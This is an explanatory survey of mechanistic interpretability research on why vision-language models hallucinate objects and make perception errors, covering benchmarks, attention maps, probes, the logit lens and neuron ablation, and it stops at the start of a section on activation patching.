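# Mechanistic interpretability of failure modes in vision-language models

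## What vision-language models are and how they fail

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use them to caption photographs, answer questions about charts, transcribe documents and operate software from screenshots. Some of the output is fluent but wrong. For example, a caption may mention a bench that isn't in the picture, or a transcript may repeat one line until the software cuts it off. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the causes of these errors inside the network. They examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and change them to see how the output changes. They need access to a model's weights to do this, so most of the evidence comes from openly released models of about 3 to 72 billion parameters. The findings may not hold for the largest current systems.

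### From pixels to an answer

A user might show a vision-language model a photograph of a plate of broccoli, with no fork in view, and ask "Is there a fork in the image?" Most open models process the photograph and question with three parts: a vision encoder, a connector, and a language model (here called the language backbone) that writes the answer.

The vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each. LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that turns up in many interpretability studies, uses an encoder from CLIP, a system whose training matched images with their captions. The encoder turns an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a grid of 24 by 24 vectors, 576 in all, as *Imp* (2024) describes it. The connector then converts these vectors to the size that the language backbone expects. In the first LLaVA model it was a single matrix. *Visual Instruction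 Tuning* (2023) gives the step as

$$\mathbf{H}_v = \mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{Z}_v$$

where $\mathbf{Z}_v$ is the encoder's output, $\mathbf{W}$ the matrix that training adjusts, and $\mathbf{H}_v$ the resulting sequence of visual tokens, vectors that each stand for part of the image. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network.

The visual tokens go into the backbone's input next to the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says that in Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, they enter the context "like the embedding of any other token". But *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) points out that no entry in the model's vocabulary corresponds to a given visual token. This is part of why researchers need special methods to read visual tokens.

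Inside the backbone, every token position has a hidden state, the vector that the model holds for that position after a given layer. Each layer adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the update is

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

where $h_l$ is the hidden state going into layer $l$, $a_l$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $m_l$ is what its MLP layer adds. The running sum is the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a "query" vector from the current position with "key" vectors at that position and earlier ones, and the closeness of each match sets how much of that position's "value" vector the head copies across. In this way a head can carry information from the visual tokens around the plate to the end of the question, where the answer begins. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron)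 works on each position separately, and its individual units are neurons.

Attention heads and MLP layers each add their output to the hidden state, so researchers can split that state into the contributions of particular heads and layers. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* describes how they use this property to extract circuits, which are sets of connected components that together produce a behaviour.

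The model's output layer turns the final hidden state at the last position into a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so if "Yes" scores one point higher than "No", it is about 2.7 times as likely. For a longer answer, the model appends the chosen token to its input and repeats the process, so an early mistake becomes part of the context for every later token.

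### Two ways to connect the image

LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL all place visual tokens in the text sequence, though the details vary. Qwen3-VL compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token. It also takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the backbone's first three layers (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). IBM's Granite models use a variant of this method (*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, 2026). If an experiment on these models alters the visual tokens only at the input, image information can still reach the backbone through the features added at its layers.

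Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision feeds the image into the language model through extra cross-attention layers instead of adding it to the text sequence. There is one after every fourth ordinary attention layer. In these layers, the queries come from the text, and the keys and values come from the image. According to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), the 11-billion-parameter version divides a 560-by-560-pixel image into 40 by 40 patches and joins the outputs of six encoder layers for each patch. Meta trained the encoder and the new layers but kept the language model's own parameters frozen.

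How a vision-language model takes in images affects how researchers can trace visual information through it. In LLaVA, the backbone updates the visual tokens layer by layer, so a researcher can follow an image patch through the whole network. Llama 3.2 Vision has no visual-token positions in its residual stream, and image information reaches the text only at the cross-attention layers. This makes it easier to find where image information enters, but results about visual tokens in LLaVA have no direct counterpart in Llama 3.2 Vision.

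### The kinds of failure

A hallucination is output that asserts visual content the image does not contain. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) reported a system that captioned a photograph with no fork in it "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork." Models can also hallucinate attributes, such as describing a dog that is lying down as running, or relations, such as reporting that two people are touching when they stand apart.

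To investigate errors like the fork, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. For this photograph, the image model proposed bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model proposed fork, spoon and bowl. The error therefore matched a language prior, the answer a model favours because of its training or the wording of the question, whatever the image shows. Across the captioning systems they compared, those that hallucinated more also tended to make more errors of this sort. The systems were small recurrent networks that predate today's models, but the pattern reappeared five years later. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) studied four early vision-language models and found that roughly half of the objects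 they hallucinated were among the ten most frequent in MSCOCO, a photograph collection from which developers had built much of the training data. This correlation with the data does not show what happens inside the network.

A false premise in the user's prompt can also lead a model to describe an object that isn't there. If a user asks "What colour is the fork?" about the broccoli photograph, the model may answer "silver" instead of saying that there is no fork. The prompt's effect can be hard to separate from that of the model's prior, because both favour the wrong answer when the absent object is a likely one.

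Other failures are not hallucinations in this sense. A model may correctly identify the Eiffel Tower but say it was completed in 1925 instead of 1889. The photograph does not contain the date, so the model failed either to recall the fact or to link the recognised object to it. In a repetition loop, a model repeats the same tokens, phrases or list entries until generation is cut off. For example, a model asked to list what is on a shelf may write "a glass jar" several hundred times, even if each entry accurately describes the first jar.

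### How researchers count errors

The most common test for invented objects is POPE, introduced by Li and colleagues, which asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" The standard version uses 500 MSCOCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. Its three splits differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random split draws them by chance, the popular split uses the most frequent objects in the collection, and the adversarial split uses those that most often appear with the objects in the photograph. For a photograph of a plate of food, that might be a fork. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the original test, had 89% accuracy on the random split but 74% on the adversarial one.

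POPE's main metric is F1, which combines precision (how many of the "yes" answers are right) with recall (how many of the objects present get a "yes"). A model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 50% but an F1 of 67%. One of the five models did this, and LLaVA came close, answering "yes" to 99% of the adversarial questions. A POPE score means little without the share of "yes" answers, and a method that merely makes a model answer "no" more often can appear to improve visual grounding, which is how closely the answer depends on the image.

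Some of POPE's labels are also wrong. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked the labels for all 500 photographs. Of the questions labeled "yes", 9.3% were mislabeled and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labeled "no". With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first to tenth of 17 models by average F1. Because of these errors, and because many models already scored above 90% on both kinds of question, the gain of a point or two on POPE reported for many proposed fixes is weak evidence that they work.

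Captions need a different measure. CHAIR, from Rohrbach and colleagues, matches the nouns in a caption against the objects known to be in the photograph and yields two numbers:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

One of their examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a photograph without a bench. One of the three objects it mentions (person, phone, bench) is absent, so the first score is one third. The second score counts the whole caption as an error.

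CHAIR scores depend heavily on how much a model writes. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its captions grew about 40% longer and the share with a hallucinated object rose from 33% to 63%. Researchers now often ask for much longer text. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, requests a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens. Scores from different set-ups are therefore not comparable, and a model can improve its score by mentioning fewer objects.

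*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) annotates 1,004 images with the objects present, their attributes (state, number and action), whether pairs of objects touch, and absent objects that a model would be likely to imagine. For captions, it reports the CHAIR score and coverage, the share of the annotated objects that the caption mentions. GPT-4V's captions covered far more of each image than Qwen-VL's, and a smaller share of the objects they mentioned were hallucinated (4.6% against 5.5%), but more of the captions contained at least one hallucinated object (31% against 24%).

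AMBER's yes/no questions measure each type of error separately. LLaVA-1.5 had an F1 of 83% on object existence, but only about 65% on both attributes and relations. A fix tested only on POPE has therefore not been tested on the harder types. None of the three measures would catch the jar loop, since a caption that repeats a real object contains no hallucination.

### The strongest current models

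Recent models still fail on some questions that are easy for people, although the models in those early tests are long out of date and POPE is close to its ceiling. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 such questions, 316 of them with an image. The questions form families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this score. If their errors had fallen at random, the average would have been closer to 60%, so the errors cluster on particular questions.

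Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). In another 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, or accepted a false premise. Extra reasoning helped little on visual tasks. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its strict score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but by only 3 on visual ones. The visual questions were the easiest category for people and the hardest for the models.

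These rates do not describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. An AI judge assigned the causes, though a second judge agreed on 84% of cases. More importantly, the label "visual perception" is based on the model's answer and doesn't identify where in the model the error began. A miscount could begin in the vision encoder, if it blurs two overlapping keys into one, or in the backbone, if it receives both keys and still produces the wrong number. On average, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. The image is the same on every try, so at least some of those errors probably arise after encoding, although the correct answers could also be lucky guesses.

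### Three questions about one wrong answer

When a model answers "yes" to the fork question, its hidden states may still encode that the image contains no fork. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from hidden states, can test this. The logit lens, which turns a middle layer's hidden state into token scores, gives a rougher indication.

A probe can decode "no fork" from a layer whose contents never influence the answer, so probing alone cannot show whether that information affects the output. Testing this requires an intervention, such as activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes.

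Patching a whole layer may change a model's answer from "yes" to "no" without showing which of the layer's heads or neurons caused the change. To find those, researchers have to switch off or replace components one at a time or in small groups. Even then, another component can sometimes take over the function of the one they removed, which hides its contribution.

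## What attention maps and hidden states reveal about errors

An attention map shows which parts of an image a model's attention heads drew on while the model produced a word. Software usually displays it as a heat map over the picture, with bright patches marking the visual tokens that received the most attention. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and found almost no support for the idea that these maps indicate whether an answer is reliable, which they call the Attention-Confidence Assumption. Under this assumption, a model that reports a fork is more likely to be right if the bright area covers a fork than if the brightness is scattered over the tablecloth. The hidden states of the same models predicted errors much better, although it is less clear what information the predictors were using.

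### Attention and hallucination in captions

*OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) made an early link between hallucination and a model's attention to the text it had already written. It plotted the attention among the words of long image descriptions, with a row for each new token and a column for each earlier one. Some plots had a bright vertical stripe, meaning that every later token attended strongly to the same earlier one, often a full stop or a quotation mark. The paper called these "summary tokens" and proposed that they collect information from the preceding text, and that the model then relies on this information instead of the image. After writing "road", for example, the model might mention cars that aren't there. Hallucinations often began within ten tokens of a stripe, and on 5,000 MSCOCO photographs, CHAIR hallucination scores rose with the number of summary tokens already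 in the caption.

OPERA measures a stripe by multiplying the attention weights down each column, within a window of recent tokens, and taking the largest product:

$$\phi = \max_{j} \prod_{i=j}^{t-1} \sigma\,\omega_{i,j}$$

Here $\omega_{i,j}$ is the attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, $t-1$ is the latest token, and $\sigma$ is a scaling factor. A single low weight makes the product small, so only a token that all later tokens attend to gets a high score. The method then penalises continuations with a high $\phi$, and if the stripe persists, it goes back to the summary token and picks a different next word. The window leaves out the visual tokens, so the score doesn't measure attention to the image, and the claim that the model neglects the image after a summary token is an interpretation.

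A word's position in the caption could produce the same correlation, because later words have more full stops before them and models hallucinate more in the later parts of a caption. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, ranked the objects in captions only by how late each one first appeared. Across six open models, a hallucinated object ranked above a real one about 80% of the time. The best of five detectors that use the model's internals, which adds up each word's attention to the image, reached 81%.

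Chen and colleagues then checked whether the detectors depended on position. They deleted the sentences before an object, which moves it earlier in the caption, or replaced them with filler, which leaves it roughly where it was. Position accounted for about 93% of the resulting change in the image-attention detector's score, and 98% for a detector based on attention to earlier text. After one change to the prompt, the performance of detectors that relied on position fell to near chance.

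A word's position in a caption can even reverse the apparent relationship between attention and hallucination, an example of Simpson's paradox. In captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, real objects received more image attention on average than hallucinated ones, as is usually assumed. But when *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani et al., 2026) compared words at the same position, the hallucinated objects received as much attention or more at most positions. As an invented example, suppose early words get 10 units of image attention if the object is real and 11 if it is hallucinated, while late words get 4 and 5. If 80% of the real objects but only 20% of the hallucinated ones come early, the averages are 8.8 for real objects and 6.2 for hallucinated ones. Repetition has a similar effect, because a first mention draws more image attention than a later one and models repeat real objects more often.

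### Sharp attention and correct answers

Short answers to questions largely avoid the problem of position. Mann and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 3,090 items: 1,000 from POPE's adversarial split, 90 open-ended questions, and 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations. For each layer, they averaged the attention maps over all heads and over the tokens of the answer. They then measured how concentrated the resulting map was. One measure was spatial entropy,

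$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of image attention on patch $i$. It is zero when a single patch gets all the attention. With natural logarithms, it reaches about 6.4 when the attention spreads evenly over the 576 patches of LLaVA-1.5. The other measure keeps the patches that hold the top 30% of the attention and counts how many separate clusters they form, leaving out the largest.

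Neither cluster count nor entropy predicted whether the answer was right. Their correlations with correctness were 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012, respectively. A classifier trained on 11 such features reached an accuracy of only 52% to 55%. Yet the attended patches did matter. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Masking the same number of random patches would show how much of that drop is specific to the attended ones.

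The two results are compatible because the correlation depends on whether attention differs between right and wrong answers, while masking shows what happens when the model loses the information. For example, a model might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and attend to the relevant region in 63 of those 70 cases and in 27 of the 30 others. The rate is 90% in both groups, so attention would not help identify which answers are wrong, but masking the region would still greatly reduce accuracy. Most of this model's errors would arise after the attention heads had retrieved the information, when later components turn it into an answer.

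In one case from the study, PaliGemma saw a photograph of a dog wearing a red collar on a surfboard. It answered "No" to "Is the dog wearing a collar?", although its attention was tightly focused on the dog. In another case, its attention formed three clusters for three baseball players, but the model answered "Four" with 92% probability.

Other cases suggest that sharpness is the wrong thing to measure. Attention was scattered for 22% of the correct answers, often on questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day is rainy. The ideal map for that question may have no focus, while an ideal map for three players has three clusters. Pooling different types of question could hide a relationship that holds within one type. A larger network that received LLaVA's full attention maps from all 32 layers ranked right answers above wrong ones 72.5% of the time, which was better than the summary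 measures. The location of the attention therefore carries some information that its overall shape does not, though the network could also have used the maps to recognise the type of question.

### Where the attention lands

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used a dataset in which people had marked the region of each image that contains the evidence for the answer. They compared the attention per visual token inside and outside that region. Attention went mostly to the text of the question in the early layers. In the deeper layers it concentrated on the marked evidence, even when the answer was wrong. In one failure, the deep layers attended to the right part of the picture, but the model's answer linked "logitech" to "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in training text.

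Liu and colleagues call this "seeing but not believing", which claims slightly more than they measured. An attention weight shows where a head took information from, but not what the information was, and a vision encoder may have blurred the detail beforehand. Their second experiment offers some evidence that the detail was usable. They darkened the parts of the image that the deep layers had attended to least, then asked the question again. Exact-match accuracy rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points across eight models on four tests that mostly require reading text in images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 73.4% to 78.4%, and Gemma 3 27B from 69.3% to 75.3%. The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, is weaker evidence about that model's own attention because, for technical reasons, Liu and colleagues used attention maps from Qwen2.5-VL to darken the images for the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL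 models.

Both studies averaged over attention heads, which can hide the few that follow the relevant region. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, searched for such heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. They gave the model strips of six comic panels, asked about each panel in turn, and scored every head by how much of its attention fell on the panel in question:

$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

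where $A_{k,k}$ is the attention that the head gives to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$. They took the 100 highest-scoring heads of the model's 1,152 and called them gaze heads. Most of them lie in layers 20 to 28. When the model narrated a whole strip without being asked about any particular panel, their attention stayed on the first panel during its description and moved to the next within a few tokens of the text moving on.

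These heads also influence what the model describes. When Gandikota and Bau forced the heads' attention onto a chosen panel, the answer matched that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 14.6% when they redirected other heads and 16.7% by chance. Redirecting all 1,152 heads produced gibberish. On MSCOCO photographs, redirecting these heads made the model name the object in the chosen region 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for other heads.

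Averaging across heads can dilute a pattern like this. If 4 of a layer's 32 heads put 80% of their image attention on the correct panel and the other 28 spread theirs evenly over all six panels, the average map puts only about 25% on the correct panel, slightly above the 17% expected by chance. This may have affected Mann and colleagues' result for Qwen2-VL, a model in which Gandikota and Bau found gaze heads that redirect the answer 66% of the time.

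Averaging over heads probably doesn't fully explain the weak link Mann and colleagues found between attention structure and correctness, though. Liu and colleagues also averaged over heads, and the evidence region still stood out. When Mann and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the heads that contributed most to the answer's logits, attention structure explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness in PaliGemma (a correlation of about 0.28) and less than 1% in the other two models. LLaVA also seems to have no comparable set of gaze heads. The best redirection rate was 39% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 35% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, where other heads achieved 27%. Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads form only when developers train the vision encoder together with the language model, which LLaVA's developers did not do, but they haven't tested this in a controlled comparison.

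A gaze head can attend to the region being described even when the description is wrong. If a model calls a red collar a scarf, its gaze heads may well be attending to the collar. Gandikota and Bau did not compare right and wrong answers, and they leave open whether these heads play a part in hallucination. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of Qwen3-VL, suggests several places where an answer could go wrong. When the question asks for the letter inside a star, one group of heads matches the word "star" to a panel, another carries that panel's location to the point where the answer begins, and the gaze heads then read the letter. A mismatch in the first step would direct the gaze heads to the wrong panel, but they would still attend to the right one if the error came after the reading. The study also found that heads chosen for their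 effect on the answer did this reading better than heads chosen for where they attend. Other researchers take a similar approach to finding hallucination heads, by switching heads off.

### How a probe predicts errors

Attention weights describe the movement of information. To examine the information itself, researchers train probes on hidden states. For an error probe, they run a model on thousands of questions, save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position for each one, and label the model's answer as right or wrong. A linear probe then learns a weight for every number in the hidden state:

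$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are the learned weights and offset, and $p$ is the estimated probability of an error. The model itself stays fixed. The researchers score the probe on questions they kept out of its training.

Accuracy can be misleading because errors are often rare. In the captions that Zohrabi and colleagues studied, a classifier that called every object real would have been right more than 84% of the time. Most studies therefore report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Suppose a probe gives two errors scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The error has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives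 1.

On POPE's adversarial questions, Mann and colleagues' linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.971 in Qwen2-VL, 0.956 in LLaVA and 0.738 in PaliGemma, using the best layer in each model. The attention measures scored 0.50 in all three models, and the probability each model assigned to its own answer scored 0.53 to 0.55.

The highest scores warrant caution. The paper lists the same three probe scores for LLaVA-Bench, a set of 90 open-ended questions. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the LLaVA-Bench figures add no independent support. Elsewhere the paper reports an AUROC of only 0.620 for a linear probe on the last hidden state. Qwen2-VL's overall accuracy was 28.8%, worse than guessing would achieve on yes/no questions, so some of its errors may lie in the format or scoring of the answers, which a probe could learn to recognise. On two other datasets, VQA v2 and TextVQA, the probes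 scored between 0.72 and 0.85, and the model's own confidence was the better predictor in three of the six comparisons.

Agreement among sampled answers was the most consistent predictor of correctness across the three models, and measuring it required no access to their internals. Mann and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how often the answers matched. Agreement correlated with correctness at 0.43, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81. When all ten answers agreed, they were right 90.8% of the time. The method requires ten times as much computing as a single answer, and it can't catch an error that the model makes every time. For example, a strong enough language prior would lead the model to report the same nonexistent fork next to the broccoli in all ten answers.

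### Reading a middle layer with the logit lens

A probe needs labelled examples. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020, needs none. It applies the model's own output layer to the hidden state of an earlier layer:

$$\text{logits}_l = W_U \,\text{Norm}(h_l)$$

where $h_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, $\text{Norm}$ is the rescaling that the model applies before its output layer, and $W_U$ is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a rough indication of what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer.

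For a small example, take a model whose hidden state has two numbers and ignore the rescaling. Let the row for "Yes" be (1, 0.5) and the row for "No" be (0.5, 1). The user asks about the absent fork. If the hidden state after layer 20 is (1, 3), the logits are

$$\text{Yes: } 1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2.5 \qquad \text{No: } 0.5 \times 1 + 1 \times 3 = 3.5$$

and "No" leads by one point. If the final hidden state is (4, 2), "Yes" has 5 and "No" has 4, and the model gives the wrong answer. The lead of "No" over "Yes" has gone from +1 to −1.

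The lens can also divide this change between the MLP layers and the attention heads. Between layer 20 and the end, the hidden state changed by (3, −1). If the MLP layers contributed (2, −1) and the attention heads contributed (1, 0), then the MLP layers account for 1.5 of the 2 points lost and the heads account for 0.5.

Mann and colleagues used this method to track the correct token's lead over its strongest competitor. In LLaVA, right and wrong answers began to diverge around layer 21 of 32 and differed most at layer 24, while the lead was largest in the final layer. In PaliGemma, the difference peaked at layer 14 of 18. MLP layers supplied 82% of the growth at the peak in LLaVA, 68% in Qwen2-VL and 48% in PaliGemma. For the surfing dog, "Yes" gained probability over the first ten layers and then lost it by layer 14. This suggests that the network had some information about the collar and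 that a later step overrode it.

The logit lens may miss an answer that an earlier layer contains. The output layer is trained on final hidden states, and earlier layers may hold the same information in a form that it does not translate into the right word.

### Switching off the neurons behind a probe

If a probe relies on a few neurons, researchers can switch them off and see whether the model's answers change. Mann and colleagues switched off the five neurons in LLaVA's last layer that a sparse probe ranked highest. Accuracy on 200 questions fell from 54.5% to 52.5%, and accuracy on the object-identification questions among them fell from 100% to 91.7%. Switching off any one of the five alone, or five random neurons, changed nothing.

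Performance hardly changed in the other two models. PaliGemma lost 0.7 points with its ten most predictive neurons turned off, and 1 point with 1,000 random neurons turned off, about half the width of the layer. Qwen2-VL did no worse with 2,000 random neurons turned off. Mann and colleagues conclude that LLaVA's answers depend on a fragile bottleneck near the end of the network, whereas the other models spread the same work across many neurons.

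The evidence for this contrast is weak. LLaVA's overall drop was only four answers out of 200. The large removals in PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL took out random neurons, and removing random neurons made no difference in LLaVA either, although that test removed only five. LLaVA might also keep its accuracy if half a layer's neurons were removed at random. Qwen2-VL started at 55% accuracy on the 100 questions used. If most of them had two possible answers, it was already near chance and its accuracy could not fall much further.

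### Predicting a hallucination before the first word

An error probe that worked before the model had written anything would let a system decline a risky question or pass it to a stronger model. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of early probe on eight open models of 2 to 12 billion parameters, using 10,000 image-question pairs from six existing benchmarks. GPT-4 compared each model's answer with the reference answer and labelled it as hallucinated or not. On a sample of 200, its labels matched the consensus of three human annotators 97% of the time.

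Kogilathota and colleagues passed each image and question through each model once and recorded the average output of the vision encoder, the hidden state of the last visual token, and the hidden state of the last token of the question. They trained a separate probe on each of these three representations, using 80% of the items. The probes were small neural networks with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, so they could detect more complicated patterns than a linear probe.

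At the backbone's final layer, the last question token gave the best predictions, with an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.69 for both the vision encoder's output and the last visual token. FastVLM-7B was the exception, with 0.61 for the question token and 0.70 for the visual token. In Gemma 3 12B, the question token's score rose steadily from 0.72 in the first layer to 0.93 in the last.

Some of the probes' success probably comes from recognising hard questions. The rate of hallucination ranged from 6% to 47% across eight subject areas, so a probe can do better than chance by identifying the subject. When Kogilathota and colleagues scored the question-token probes within one area at a time, the average AUROC was below the pooled 0.87 in every area. It was 0.86 for recognising attributes, 0.69 for questions about knowledge and identity, and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for questions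 about video and time.

The result for Llama 3.2 Vision supports the same conclusion. A probe on its first layer had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.90 at the last. Image information enters this model only through its cross-attention layers, and the first of those comes later, so the hidden state at the first layer should contain nothing about the image. If that is right, most of the probe's success came from the wording of the question, which can indicate that a question is risky but not whether the model has misread this particular picture.

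### Answers that do not need the image

A model may answer a question about whether an X-ray shows pneumonia as though it had examined the X-ray, even when none is attached. Researchers call such an answer a mirage. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the same behaviour when the image is present. The answer alone can't reveal it, so they ran every question with and without the image. They labelled the response to the image as mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and as not mirage-like if, without the image, the model said it could not answer. These labels are rough because a model can examine an X-ray properly and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it.

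Questions that invite a mirage may differ in topic or style from those that don't, and a probe could learn those differences instead of the mirage itself. To prevent this, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question four times. When different versions of a question got different labels, they paired one response of each type, so the image was the same and the wording of the question nearly the same. As a baseline, they also trained a simple classifier on only the text of the responses. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on the residual stream, across three medical and academic benchmarks combined.

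| Model and training data | Linear probe | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, matched pairs | 72.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, matched pairs | 61.2% | 52.2% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, all examples | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, all examples | 59.0% | 72.8% |

The hidden states predicted the label 7 to 9 points better than the text-only classifier on matched pairs, but worse than it on unpaired data. A study that used only the unpaired data and no text baseline could have reported the 71% for Ovis as evidence of a mirage signal in the hidden states, even though the text alone predicted the label better.

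Ben-Levi and colleagues got much higher accuracy, 91.8% for Ovis and 77.4% for Qwen, by subtracting the hidden states of the run without the image from those of the run with it. This result is harder to interpret because the labels come from comparing the same two runs. If the model answers in one run and refuses in the other, the hidden states will differ for that reason alone, and the probe may be detecting little more than the refusal.

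They also propose that mirages have two causes. In some cases, the question's text gives the answer away. In others, the model behaves as if it had constructed a false image internally. To separate these, they measured how much the question raises the probability of the correct answer $a^*$ when there is no image:

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid \text{question}) - \log p(a^* \mid \text{“What is the answer?”})$$

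In Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, so the text made the correct answer about three times as likely. On the radiology questions of VQA-RAD, the average was −0.41, so the text did not help. Mirages still occurred on VQA-RAD, and the probes trained on pairs separated them best there, with accuracies of 75% and 72%. This is compatible with a distinct, image-like process, but Ben-Levi and colleagues present that as a hypothesis. None of their experiments tests whether changing a hidden state removes the mirage.

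### What else a probe could be reading

Besides the difficulty of a question and the position of a word, a probe can use the model's upcoming answer as a shortcut for predicting errors. Suppose a model answers 100 POPE questions, half of them about objects that are present. It says "yes" to all 50 present objects and, wrongly, to 20 of the absent ones, so every error is a "yes". A probe that detects only the upcoming "yes" would predict errors with an AUROC of 0.69, with no information about whether the object is there. The object's name is another possible shortcut. Models are more likely to wrongly report a fork than a giraffe in a photograph of dinner, so a probe could predict errors by recognising common tableware.

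One remedy is to make such clues useless during training. In HaloProbe, Zohrabi and colleagues balance the training data so that real and hallucinated objects are equally common at each position and number of mentions. A classifier trained on this data gives a probability $f$ that the object is real, and it can't gain anything from position alone. A second classifier, which has access only to position and repetition, gives a probability $g$ from the natural data. The method then multiplies the odds:

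$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{g}{1-g}$$

Suppose an object appears early in the caption, where 90% of objects are real, but the model's internal signals indicate only a 20% chance that it is real. Multiplying the odds gives 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, or a 69% probability that the object is real. Keeping the two estimates separate shows how much the internal signals add to what the caption alone reveals.

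Another problem is that a powerful probe can memorise, which control tasks help detect. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced these tasks for language models in 2019. For a vision-language model, a researcher could assign each object name a fixed random label, such as 1 for "fork" and 0 for "bench", and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If it gets 85% on this task and 90% on real errors, the 90% is weak evidence that the model encodes its own mistakes. The concern applies particularly to large probes. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a HALP probe has about two million weights in its first layer and is trained on 8,000 examples.

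Testing a probe on a new dataset can expose shortcuts that nobody thought to control for. HALP's test items came from the same six benchmarks as its training items, so learning a pattern specific to one benchmark would also help a probe on the test. A stricter test would train the probe on five benchmarks and score it on the sixth. Transfer to a different model is harder still, because a probe trained on one model's responses normally needs new labels for another's. *HalluWord* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, contains 9,000 responses from six models to the same 1,500 image-question pairs, with the individual hallucinated words labeled, so researchers can compare probes across models.

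Even a probe that passes all these tests might detect information that the model never uses. This matters when lens and probe readings seem to show the right answer inside a model that gives the wrong one, as with pictures of blue bananas and some errors on POPE.

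## How activation patching works when the input is an image

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another, which can test whether the model uses the information that a probe detects. The method comes from research on text-only models, where a researcher can swap "Paris" for "Rome" and leave the rest of the sentence alone. Images are harder to edit this precisely, and a single object can occupy dozens of visual tokens. Researchers who patch vision-language models therefore have to make several choices that can affect the result.

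### Three runs and a score

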